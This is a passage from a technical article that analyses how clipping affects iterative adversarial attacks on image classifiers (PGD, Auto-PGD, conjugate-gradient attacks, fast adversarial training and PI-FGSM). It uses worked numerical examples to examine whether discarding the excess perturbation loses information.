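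Doldo and colleagues tested this on 12 robust models from RobustBench, a public collection, with steps of $\epsilon/4$ and a limit of 1,000 steps per image. It cut gradient computations by about 90% or more on four of the five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. On the CIFAR models, the reduction ranged from under 2% to 96%. On the model with the 96% reduction, the attack entered a cycle after 33 steps for the median image that resisted it. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no reduction, the attack ran for all 1,000 steps on the median resistant image without entering a cycle. The paper doesn't explain why these two models differ from the others.

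PGD's successful attacks usually took no more than about three steps on all 12 models, so nearly all of the computation went into images on which it never succeeded. With a limit of 100 steps, which is closer to common practice, the savings were between 20% and 60% in several cases.

Most of the simple cycles had length two. Longer cycles were more common on CIFAR than on ImageNet, and Doldo and colleagues saw none longer than two steps in the interior of the ball. For one CIFAR-10 image in a two-step cycle, the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled close to 0.7. If a share $q$ of the signs differ between two gradients, this similarity is $1-2q$, so about 15% of the signs flipped at every step and 85% stayed the same. A value whose gradient sign stays the same would keep moving in one direction, and the cycle could not repeat, unless the bound stopped it. About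 85% of the values in that image must therefore have been at the bound.

### Momentum and shrinking steps

In the two-pixel example, a step of 2 would take the second pixel from 0 to its best value, where it stays because its gradient is zero. Shrinking the step is one of the main ideas of Auto-PGD, the attack at the core of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) proposed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They object to a fixed step because the result depends heavily on its size, the loss stops improving after a few iterations no matter how many more the attacker runs, and plain PGD does not adjust when progress stalls.

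Auto-PGD first takes an ordinary clipped sign step, now with a variable size $\eta$, and then mixes it with the previous move:

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)\big),$$
$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big).$$

The last term, the momentum, uses the image's actual change after clipping, so a pixel that has stayed at the bound contributes zero. Auto-PGD therefore carries forward past movement but not the residuals from earlier clipping.

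The step starts at $2\epsilon$. At fixed checkpoints, which for 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, the algorithm halves the step if either of two things has happened:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step was already at its present size then.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best image it has found. Croce and Hein included the condition on the best loss to prevent cycles. A two-step cycle would usually fail the 75% test, because the loss can rise on at most every other step. A four-step cycle can pass that test, with three rises and one large fall, so the condition on the best loss is needed to detect it.

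Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It did better still with two other losses. The average gain was modest. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with Auto-PGD and 54.84% with the most consistent fixed-step version. Auto-PGD lost mostly on models with uninformative gradients, where a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked better because it amounts to a random search.

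Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is the stronger attack. They point out that in the original comparison, fixed-step PGD used some of its iterations repeating cycles when it could have restarted from a new random point. They tested both attacks on seven CIFAR models, with up to 500 iterations per image. A single run of fixed-step PGD reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on five of the seven models, by 7 to 11 percentage points on four of them.

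Those large margins are doubtful. Doldo and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 model Carmon2019 has 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Yamamura, Sato and colleagues attacked the same model with a single 100-iteration run of Auto-PGD. The accuracy calculated from their success rate is about 60.6%, which would make Auto-PGD the stronger attack. They used a different loss, but Doldo and colleagues say that changing the loss made only a marginal difference in their tests. The configuration of Auto-PGD seems a likelier cause. On the three models without a large margin, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other.

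A cleaner comparison in the same experiment kept the fixed-step attack and changed only what happened after a cycle. Jumping to a new random start instead of stopping lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points. On these models, cycles therefore took up a great deal of computing time but rarely kept the attack from finding a successful perturbation.

### How far successive points move

Yamamura and colleagues kept Auto-PGD's schedule of step sizes but changed the direction. Their attack borrows from the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique for solving linear equations and optimisation problems, which combines each new gradient with the previous search direction:

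$$s^t = g^t + \beta^t s^{t-1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(s^t)\big),$$

$$\beta^t = \frac{\langle g^t,\; g^t - g^{t-1}\rangle}{\langle s^{t-1},\; g^{t-1} - g^t\rangle}.$$

The coefficient $\beta^t$, which is unrelated to the amplification factor of PI-FGSM, depends on how the gradient has changed since the last step. When it is negative, the attack subtracts the old direction, and some saturated pixels may move inward even though their gradients point outward. The direction $s^t$ is also never clipped, so it keeps information about earlier gradients even at saturated pixels.

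They measured the Euclidean distance between successive images and found that the conjugate-gradient attack moved further per step than Auto-PGD. To measure how much of the update distance was "wasted by the projection", they also divided the length of the residual in Auto-PGD's sign step by the distance the image finally moved. This ratio was higher for Auto-PGD, and they conclude that the projection was returning its images close to earlier ones. They plot both results as curves but give no numbers.

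The two measurements are less independent than they look. Take a step of $2\epsilon$ from an image whose pixels are all at the bound, and ignore momentum. A pixel with an inward sign crosses to the opposite bound and leaves no residual. A pixel with an outward sign doesn't move and leaves a residual of $2\epsilon$. If a share $q$ of the signs point inward, the ratio of residual to movement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

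which is 3 when a tenth of the signs point inward and 1 when half of them do. A high ratio therefore mostly means that few pixels changed direction. It doesn't show that the attack could have put the excess to use.

With five restarts each, the conjugate-gradient attack had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models, usually by less than one percentage point and at most by 6.1. The extra movement may have helped by directing it toward more wrong labels. On the CIFAR-10 images in one analysis, the most likely wrong label changed at least once during 42% of conjugate-gradient attacks but only 1.4% of Auto-PGD attacks. Where the conjugate-gradient attack succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, the two were nearly always directed at different labels.

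Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* by making the points move even further. They had found that $|\beta^t|$ sometimes reached about 500, which makes the new direction almost the same as the old one. Their version recomputes an oversized coefficient from gradients scaled to length 1 and uses the result if it is smaller. With this change, successive points lay further apart. They also retuned the checkpoints so that the first step size lasts for 43% of the budget instead of 22%.

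With both changes and 100 iterations, the new attack beat Auto-PGD and the earlier conjugate-gradient attack on most of 30 models. It typically lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points more than Auto-PGD did, and by 0.1 to 0.4 points more than the earlier attack did. On CIFAR models, the earlier attack overtook the new one at 400 or more iterations. Longer moves thus seem to help a short attack explore the ball, but they do not replace small steps later on.

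### Very small steps

The cycle in the two-pixel example is $\alpha$ wide, so it narrows as the step size shrinks. Weigand and colleagues study the limit in which the step size goes to zero and the number of steps grows in proportion. The path of clipped sign steps then approaches a gradient flow, a continuous curve along which the loss rises as fast as possible under an L-infinity speed limit. This limit caps how fast each pixel can change, but lets all pixels change at the maximum rate together. Clipping lets the curve move along the boundary of the epsilon ball but not cross it.

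The theorem assumes that the loss is continuously differentiable and that its gradient is Lipschitz continuous, which means it cannot change abruptly. It also requires the L-infinity norm for both the step and the bound. It guarantees convergence only for some sequence of shrinking step sizes, and the limiting curve may not be unique. If a pixel has no effect on the loss, one valid curve moves it and another leaves it unchanged. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, whose gradients jump, so they don't meet the smoothness condition. The theorem is most useful as a description of what I-FGSM approximates with tiny steps, and it gives little information about an attack with steps of $\epsilon/4$ or $2\epsilon$.

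### A random start and a single step

With only one step, there is a simple formula for the effect of the clip. Start a pixel at a perturbation $u$ drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, take one sign step of size $\alpha \le 2\epsilon$, and clip. Assume that the sign doesn't depend on the pixel's own starting value, which is reasonable when it is one of thousands. By symmetry we can take the sign as positive, so that

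$$\delta = \min(u+\alpha,\ \epsilon).$$

The clip acts when $u > \epsilon-\alpha$, which has probability $\alpha/(2\epsilon)$, and the squared perturbation is then $\epsilon^2$. Otherwise, $w = u+\alpha$ lies between $\alpha-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\left[\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon} w^2\,dw + \alpha\epsilon^2\right] = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\left[\frac{\epsilon^3-(\alpha-\epsilon)^3}{3} + \alpha\epsilon^2\right].$$

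Expanding the cube cancels the terms in $\alpha\epsilon^2$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}.$$

The average residual is $\alpha^2/(4\epsilon)$, so the pixel moves by $\alpha - \alpha^2/(4\epsilon)$ on average.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Share of pixels clipped | Root mean square of $\delta$ | Average move along the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
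| 0 | 0% | $0.58\epsilon$ | 0 |
| $0.5\epsilon$ | 25% | $0.66\epsilon$ | $0.44\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon$ | 50% | $0.82\epsilon$ | $0.75\epsilon$ |
| $1.25\epsilon$ | 62.5% | $0.89\epsilon$ | $0.86\epsilon$ |
| $2\epsilon$ | 100% | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

The row for $1.25\epsilon$ matters because Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) recommended that step size for fast adversarial training, which uses one attack step per training image instead of many. *SORA* (2026) gives the recipe as a uniform random start and a step of 10/255 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The random start was meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM images suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero around the 23rd pass through the data,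 while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training images more varied, since plain FGSM uses only the corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD images after moving every pixel's perturbation to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The network's robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for one trained on ordinary PGD images, so variety wasn't necessary.

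They proposed instead that the random start and the clip simply shorten the perturbation, which keeps it in the region where the linear approximation is accurate. They derived the mean-square formula above to show this. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the root mean square of $0.89\epsilon$ is about 7/255, so they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, without randomness. When they stopped training before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with the random start. Plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step gave 36.4%. The random start also failed at larger bounds, with accuracy falling to zero at $\epsilon = 10/255$.

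de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a method that doesn't fit this explanation. They draw the noise from a range twice as wide, $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$, add a sign step of size $\epsilon$, and do not clip to the ball around the clean image. The root mean square perturbation is then $\sqrt{4/3+1}\,\epsilon \approx 1.53\epsilon$, far longer than before, yet training avoided catastrophic overfitting at large bounds. It matched or beat a special penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had designed for the same purpose, at about a third of the cost.

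Restoring the clip made the trained networks clearly less robust, and stronger noise made the drop in robustness larger. de Jorge and colleagues attribute this to a smaller effective sign step, which leaves training images that resemble random noise. With noise up to $2\epsilon$ and a step of $\epsilon$, the noise alone puts a quarter of the pixels past the bound in the direction of the sign step, so the step doesn't change their clipped values. Averaged over all pixels, the clip halves the sign step's contribution.

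Leaving out the clip is acceptable here because a training image doesn't have to stay in the epsilon ball. De Jorge and colleagues measured robustness afterwards using PGD with the usual bound.

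## Whether discarding the excess loses anything

Gao and colleagues designed PI-FGSM because they believed that direct clipping wastes some of the gradient information and changes the input in unexpected ways. Their argument uses a linear score, $D(x) = w\cdot x + b$, with one weight per pixel. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so a gradient step adds $\alpha w$ to the image and raises the score by $\alpha\|w\|_2^2$, where $\|w\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. If the step leaves the epsilon ball, clipping shortens it, and the score rises by only $\alpha_2\|w\|_2^2$, with $\alpha_2 < \alpha$.

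To check this on three pixels in a row, let their weights be 1, 5 and −2 from left to right, with $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 4$. Before clipping, the first step gives the perturbation (4, 20, −8), which would raise the score by 4 + 100 + 16 = 120. Clipping reduces the middle value to 16, so the score rises by 100 instead. The inequality holds, since $\alpha_2$ is 100/30, or about 3.3.

However, the gain of 120 belongs to an image outside the ball, which the attacker can't use. Clipping loses something only if another image inside the ball would have scored higher than the attack's final image.

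### The best point in the ball

By the argument behind FGSM, the best perturbation for a linear score is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which gains $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. In the example, that is (16, 16, −16), with a gain of 16 × 8 = 128. The clipped attack gets there in four steps:

| Step | Proposed perturbation | After the clip | Total rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 20, −8) | (4, 16, −8) | 100 |
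| 2 | (8, 36, −16) | (8, 16, −16) | 120 |
| 3 | (12, 36, −24) | (12, 16, −16) | 124 |
| 4 | (16, 36, −24) | (16, 16, −16) | 128 |

The clip removes 20 from the middle pixel at each of the last three steps, but the attack still reaches 128, the maximum score over the whole ball. The score is linear, so its gradient never changes and each pixel moves to its own limit regardless of the others. Reassigning the excess could not raise the score above 128.

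If the attack stopped after two steps, it would have gained only 120. The shortfall comes from the left pixel, which moves slowly under raw-gradient steps because its weight is small. Either an upward push or a larger step would help that pixel. Sign steps of 4 bring all three pixels to their limits in four steps with no excess.

Suppose the attacker splits the middle pixel's first excess of 4 equally between its neighbours. The perturbation becomes (6, 16, −6), and the gain is 6 + 80 + 12 = 98, which is 2 less than with plain clipping. The change to the left pixel adds 2 to the gain, but the right pixel has a negative weight, so pushing it upward subtracts 4. If the right pixel's weight were +2, clipping would give (4, 16, 8) and redistribution would give (6, 16, 10), raising the gain from 100 to 106.

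In general, a push of size $\rho$ to every neighbour changes a linear score by

$$\pm\,\rho\sum_{j} w_j ,$$

with the sum over the neighbours and the sign of the excess in front, as long as no neighbour hits its limit. The push helps only if the neighbours' weights, added together, have the same sign as the excess. Even then, it only speeds up a climb that the attack would have completed anyway.

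When the gain is already at its maximum, a push cannot raise it. An upward push of 2 on both neighbours would leave the left pixel at 16 and move the right one from −16 to −14, which lowers the gain to 124. In a running attack, the right pixel's own gradient step may outweigh the push, so the loss depends on the sizes of the push and the step.

Wasted gradient also can't explain why I-FGSM transfers poorly. The I-FGSM baseline of Gao and colleagues takes ten steps of 1.6 with $\epsilon = 16$, so it never steps outside the ball, and clipping to the ball has nothing to discard unless the attacker enlarges the steps. Yet with images made on Inception v3, the baseline transfers worse than one-step FGSM to all four of the other normally trained models.

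### What the excess might still be good for

Real classifiers aren't linear. As Weigand and colleagues proved, the clipped sign step is still the best step for the linear approximation at the current image, but a series of best steps need not lead to the best final image. An attack with few steps can end at a poor local maximum, and adding the excess from neighbouring pixels might lead to a better or worse result. There is usually little left to gain on the surrogate, because iterative attacks already fool it nearly every time.

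Discarding the excess could lose more when the perturbation is transferred to another model. Suppose the surrogate has the weights 1, 5 and −2 as before, while the target model's weights are 2, 4 and 1, so the right pixel's weight has opposite signs in the two models. The surrogate's best perturbation, (16, 16, −16), raises the target's score by 32 + 64 − 16 = 80. If redirecting the middle pixel's excess moved the right pixel from −16 to +16, the gain on the surrogate would fall from 128 to 64, but the gain on the target would rise to 112. If the target's weight on the right pixel were −1 instead, the same change would lower the target's gain from 112 to 80.

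Any such benefit comes from changing the direction of a pixel's perturbation. The attacker doesn't recover unused budget, since the right pixel was already at its limit. The excess would have to predict which direction works on the target better than the surrogate's own gradient does.

Gao and colleagues give a reason why discarding the excess might lose something. They note that different networks rely on different parts of a picture, which they call discriminative regions, but that these regions are usually clusters of pixels. They argue that the pixels most likely to exceed the bound are also more likely to lie in such a region. Pushing the surrounding pixels in the same direction would then build up a patch of perturbation where several models are sensitive.

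This hypothesis is reasonable, but its first step is uncertain. Under sign steps, the excess marks pixels whose gradient keeps its sign, however small the gradient is, and these may not be the pixels that affect the classifier's output most. Gao and colleagues argue for this connection but do not measure it. Only experiments on other models can show whether the connection makes redistribution worthwhile.

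### Rosen's gradient projection method

Gao and colleagues say their approach was inspired by J. B. Rosen's 1960 method for optimising under constraints. They describe that method as somewhat complex and computationally demanding, and say they apply its idea heuristically by moving the excess into the surrounding area. Moving the excess this way is quite different from what Rosen's method does.

Murty, in *Linear constrained NLP algorithms*, sets it out for limits that are linear. At each step, the algorithm lists the active constraints, meaning the limits that the current point is touching. It puts their coefficients into the rows of a matrix $A$ and projects the gradient onto the directions that keep all of those limits exactly met. For an attacker who wants to climb the loss with gradient $g$, the projected direction is

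$$p = Pg, \qquad P = I - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}A .$$

The algorithm then moves along $p$, going no further than the first new constraint it meets. If $p$ is zero, it computes a multiplier for each active constraint, $\lambda = (AA^\top)^{-1}Ag$. If no inequality constraint has a negative multiplier, the point meets the standard conditions for an optimum and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it drops the inequality constraint with the most negative multiplier and projects again.

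Blauth and Leithäuser (2024), in *Enforcing Mesh Quality Constraints in Shape Optimization with a Gradient Projection Method*, use a version that can drop a constraint sooner, when the length of $p$ is less than the magnitude of the most negative multiplier. Their constraints are curved, so they also need a correction after each step to get back to the constraint surface. The epsilon ball has flat faces and doesn't need this correction.

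For the epsilon ball, the formula becomes very simple. Each limit involves one pixel, so each row of $A$ has a single entry of +1 (for a pixel at $+\epsilon$) or −1 (for a pixel at $-\epsilon$) and zeros elsewhere. Then $AA^\top$ is the identity matrix, and $A^\top A$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each saturated pixel. What remains is

$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is saturated and its constraint is active,}\\ g_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,g_i .$$

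If a saturated pixel has a negative multiplier, the gradient there points back into the ball, so dropping the constraint lets the pixel move inward. The stopping rule is the same condition that PGD satisfies at a maximum.

Frangioni (2024), in *Constrained Optimization Algorithms*, gives a shorter procedure for box limits. It sets a component of the direction to zero if its variable is at a bound and the component points outward, and leaves the others unchanged. This doesn't require inverting a large matrix, so the projection itself adds little of the extra computation that Gao and colleagues mention, although searching for a good step length can require more evaluations of the model.

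On the three pixels, Rosen's method goes through

$$(0,0,0) \to (3.2,\,16,\,-6.4) \to (8,\,16,\,-16) \to (16,\,16,\,-16).$$

The first move follows the gradient (1, 5, −2) and stops when the middle pixel reaches 16. The direction then becomes (1, 0, −2), with the other two components unchanged. The algorithm never steps outside the ball, so there is no excess to redistribute to the neighbouring pixels.

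PGD belongs to a different branch of the family, one that Frangioni attributes to Goldstein and summarises as "move first, project second". Neither branch passes anything to neighbouring pixels when the limits form a box. The redistribution in PI-FGSM is a new heuristic, and Rosen's convergence theory doesn't support it.

Rosen's projection does change other pixels if a limit ties them together. Suppose the sum of the three pixels' absolute perturbations is limited and already at the limit, and each perturbation has the sign of its weight. The single row of $A$ is then (1, 1, −1), and the projected direction is about (−1.67, 2.33, 0.67). The middle pixel's perturbation grows by 2.33 in size, while the left and right pixels' perturbations shrink by 1.67 and 0.67, so the total stays the same. The algorithm reduces the perturbations of the pixels with small weights so that it can increase that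 of the pixel with the largest.

### When pixels share a budget

Discarding part of a perturbation can be a real loss under a shared budget, as in the capped L1 attacks of Shirian and colleagues. To enforce the budget $B$ and the per-pixel cap $c$ together, they replace a proposed perturbation $v$ by the nearest one that satisfies the two limits and the valid pixel range. With $l_i$ and $u_i$ for the lowest and highest perturbations that the cap and the valid range permit,

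$$z_i(\lambda) = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\; l_i,\; u_i\big).$$

The formula subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from the size of every change, sets any negative result to zero, and then applies the cap. If clipping alone meets the budget $B$, $\lambda$ is zero and the operation is the ordinary clip. Otherwise, a numerical search finds the $\lambda$ that uses exactly $B$.

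Suppose the proposed perturbation of the three pixels is (10, 30, −6), with a budget of 24 and a cap of 16. Projecting onto the budget alone gives $\lambda = 8$ and the perturbation (2, 22, 0). Clipping this to the cap gives (2, 16, 0), which uses only 18 of the 24. Projecting onto both limits together gives $\lambda = 4$ and (6, 16, −2), which uses the whole budget. With the same weights as before, the score rises by 90 instead of 82.

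Because the cap took 6 units from the middle pixel, the projection can shrink the other two less. Each of them moves in the direction of its own proposed step, whether or not it is next to the middle pixel. In PI-FGSM, by contrast, one pixel's excess determines the direction of the push on another.

Shirian and colleagues applied the joint projection after every step of three L1 attacks: APGD-L1, a version of Auto-PGD; SLIDE, which updates only the values with the largest gradients; and FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. They attacked six ordinary classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and classifier, they picked the smallest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

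That cap was 32/255 or less in every case. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, its largest change was 80% smaller, and its effective support nearly tripled. (Effective support is the squared L1 length divided by the squared L2 length, and equals $k$ when $k$ values change by the same amount.) Because the selection rule guarantees that at least 95% of the success is kept, the 97% is less informative than how small the caps could be. With a cap of 4/255, APGD-L1 succeeded on 85.0% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 89.0% without a cap.

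Projecting at every step, rather than capping the finished perturbation, helped FMN-L1 most. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, clipping at the end left APGD-L1 with 46.7% success and FMN-L1 with 3.8%, while projecting at every step gave about 92% for both. The difference is probably largest for FMN-L1 because it searches for perturbations that only just succeed, so removing any part of one tends to make it fail. The comparison combines two effects, though, because projecting during the attack keeps the budget in use and also lets the attacker compute each new gradient at an image within the cap. PGD already has the second advantage in the epsilon ball, because it clips after every step.

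Reallocation worked less well on some models. On two XCiT networks adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD-L1 fell below 95% of its original success at every cap. This training makes a network more resistant to small changes spread over many pixels, which may be why the attack still needed large changes to a few pixels.

A tighter cap sometimes raised the success rate. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that would have worked. Keeping the best of five runs halved the 4-point advantage that a cap of 64/255 gave on the ResNet-50. A cap can't improve the best possible perturbation, but it can help an imperfect search find a better one. Redistributing the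 excess within the epsilon ball might help in the same way.

A limit on the number of changed pixels also makes each pixel's result depend on the others. When Croce and Hein project onto such a limit combined with a per-pixel cap, they first clip each pixel, then rank the pixels by how much keeping each clipped change would reduce the squared distance to the proposal. Suppose only one pixel may change. The proposed change to the first pixel is 20, but its clean value is 250, so it can rise by only 5, which reduces the squared distance by 400 − 225 = 175. The proposed change to the second is 14 and needs no clipping, so keeping it reduces the squared distance by 14² = 196. The projection therefore changes the second pixel, although its proposed change was smaller.

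In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026), two of the researchers behind the capped-L1 study, tested whether it matters how the budget is distributed across the image. They used an average budget of 4/255 per value and caps of around 12/255. For a linear score, the best strategy would be to change about a third of the values by the full cap and leave the rest unchanged. The standard attacks they adapted spread the budget almost evenly, with about 11% of the total change in the most sensitive tenth of the image. They added a reward for changing pixels where the clean image's gradient was larger than average, and a penalty for changing the others. This raised the share in the most sensitive tenth to between 19% and 30%. On each of ten robust models, the success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three baselines, though a specialised L1 attack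 was still stronger.

They then shuffled the sensitivity map so that it no longer matched the image. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 10.2% without a map, 14.2% with the shuffled map and 19.6% with the real one. On ImageNet, the rates were 24.0%, 29.2% and 36.8%. About 40% of the gain on these two datasets therefore came from distributing the budget unevenly, without any information about where it should go.

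PI-FGSM needs a similar control. An attacker could push neighbouring pixels according to the excess from a different image, which would keep the clustering but remove any information about the image under attack. If transfer improved as much as it does with the image's own excess, the benefit would come from clustered perturbations in general rather than from information in the discarded excess.

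## How the patch-wise attack passes the excess to neighbouring pixels

PI-FGSM uses the same clipped sign step as I-FGSM but makes the step larger. It also keeps a running sum of how far each pixel would have moved without clipping. When this sum exceeds $\epsilon$ for some pixels, the attack gives the surrounding pixels an extra step in the same direction.

### The algorithm line by line

The attacker chooses the number of iterations $T$, the amplification factor $\beta$ (at least 1), the project factor $\gamma$ and a project kernel $W$, which is a $k$ by $k$ grid of weights. The attack starts at the clean image, $x^0 = x$, with a running sum $a^0$ of zero. Gao and colleagues then repeat these lines:

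$$\begin{aligned}
s &= \beta\,\frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t,y)\big)\\
\tilde a &= a^t + s\\
C &= \max(|\tilde a|-\epsilon,\,0)\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde a)\\
P &= \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(W*C)\\
a^{t+1} &= \tilde a + P\\
x^{t+1} &= \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^t + s + P\}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the sign step multiplied by $\beta$. With $\epsilon = 16$ and $T = 10$, the ordinary step is 1.6. Setting $\beta = 10$ makes it 16, so a single step from the clean value can reach the bound.

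The second line adds the step to the running sum, and the third computes the cut noise $C$, the part of each sum beyond $\pm\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 16, a sum of 40 gives cut noise of 24, −40 gives −24, and 10 gives zero.

In the fourth line, the asterisk stands for convolution, which here takes a weighted total of the cut noise around each pixel. The kernel has a 0 at its centre and $1/(k^2-1)$ everywhere else, so a 3 by 3 kernel gives each of the eight neighbours a weight of 1/8 and leaves out the pixel's own cut noise. The attack keeps only the sign of this total and multiplies it by $\gamma$, so the push $P$ is $+\gamma$, $-\gamma$ or zero at each pixel.

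The last two lines add the push to both the running sum and the image. Only the image is clipped, first to the epsilon ball and then to the valid pixel range.

The published version first tests whether any sum has reached $\epsilon$ and sets $C$ to zero if none has. The formula for $C$ gives zero in that case anyway, so Wang and colleagues can leave the test out when they restate the attack.

At $\beta = 1$ nothing overflows, and PI-FGSM reduces to I-FGSM. If we ignore pushes from neighbouring pixels, a pixel first overflows when its upward steps outnumber its downward ones (or the reverse) by more than $T/\beta$. With ten iterations, that takes two steps in the same direction at $\beta = 10$, three at $\beta = 5$ and five at $\beta = 2.5$.

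Gao and colleagues mostly set $\gamma$ equal to the enlarged step. They use $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 16$ with a single normally trained surrogate, and $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 8$ with several surrogates at once. In some settings, $\gamma$ is smaller than the step. With feature-denoising surrogates, for instance, $\beta = 2.5$ gives a step of 4, but $\gamma$ is 1.

The kernel size depends on the model being attacked. Gao and colleagues use 3 by 3 for normally trained models, 7 by 7 for ensemble adversarially trained models, and 21 by 21 for feature-denoising models when the surrogates are normally trained. They also tried a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearer neighbours more weight, and saw a difference of only about 1%.

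### Two iterations on a nine-pixel image

This example uses a 3 by 3 grey image with every pixel at medium brightness, so clipping to the valid pixel range has no effect. The settings are $\epsilon = 16$, $T = 10$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 16$, and the kernel is 3 by 3 with zero padding.

In the first iteration, every pixel changes by $+16$ or $-16$, and its running sum takes the same value. No sum is beyond the bound, so the cut noise is zero at every pixel and there is no push.

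If a pixel's gradient sign repeats in the second iteration, its running sum is $\pm 32$ and its cut noise is $\pm 16$. If the sign flips, both are zero. The table gives the values for one set of signs, and each cell lists the left, middle and right pixels of a row.

| Row | Signs, iteration 1 | Signs, iteration 2 | Cut noise | Push | Perturbation, clip only | Perturbation, with push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
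| Top | +, +, + | +, +, − | 16, 16, 0 | 16, 16, 16 | 16, 16, 0 | 16, 16, 16 |
| Middle | −, +, + | +, −, − | 0, 0, 0 | 16, 16, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 16, 16, 0 |
| Bottom | −, +, − | +, −, − | 0, 0, −16 | 0, −16, 0 | 0, 0, −16 | 0, −16, −16 |

Only three of the nine pixels have cut noise, the first two in the top row and the last in the bottom row. Their effect on a neighbour depends on the neighbour's own step:

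- The push reinforces the step of the left pixel in the middle row. That pixel was at −16 and its gradient now points up. The step alone would take it to 0, and the push takes it on to 16.
- The push cancels the step of the centre pixel. It was at 16 and its gradient now points down, but its neighbours' cut noise adds up to 16 + 16 − 16 = 16, so it gets an upward push and stays where it was.
- The right pixel in the middle row gets no push. It touches one pixel with cut noise of 16 and another with −16, and the two cancel. It moves from 16 to 0 by its own step.

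The attack adds up the clipped excess of the neighbouring pixels, counting upward excess as positive and downward excess as negative, and uses only the sign of the total. With these settings, the resulting push is as large as the step from the pixel's own gradient. If the two point the same way, the pixel moves to the bound in that direction wherever it started, and if they point opposite ways, it doesn't move. With a smaller $\gamma$, the pixel's own gradient outweighs the push. For example, with a step of 4 and an opposing push of 1, the pixel still moves by 3 in the direction of its own step.

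After two iterations, clipping alone leaves two adjacent pixels at $+16$. The push turns them into a block of five.

### A push of fixed size

The patch-wise update pushes neighbouring pixels by an amount that need not equal the noise the clip removes. The three pixels with cut noise have 48 units of it between them, while the pushes total 96 units. The update also never subtracts the cut noise from the pixels where it arose. Gao and colleagues write that the overflow is "properly assigned" to the surrounding regions, which suggests a more exact transfer than the formulas perform. Wang and colleagues describe the attack in similar terms.

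The attack takes the sign before multiplying by $\gamma$, so the size of the overflow sometimes doesn't matter. A lone pixel 0.1 beyond the bound would push each of its eight neighbours by 16, just as a pixel 100 beyond it would. With a 21 by 21 kernel, it would push 440 neighbours. Cut noise of $+16$ and $-16$ on either side of a pixel cancels, so that pixel isn't pushed.

The kernel's weight of $1/(k^2-1)$ is also redundant, because the attack uses only the sign of the total, and dividing by a positive number can't change that sign. On a computer, rounding can leave a tiny remainder where unequal amounts of clipped noise should cancel exactly, and the attack would turn that remainder into a full-sized step.

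The final clip still discards whatever lies outside the ball, and it now discards more. The perturbation at the top left pixel reaches 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 before the clip, which removes 32 of it, twice as much as it would without the push. Over the whole grid, the clip removes 80 units in the second iteration, compared with 48 without redistribution.

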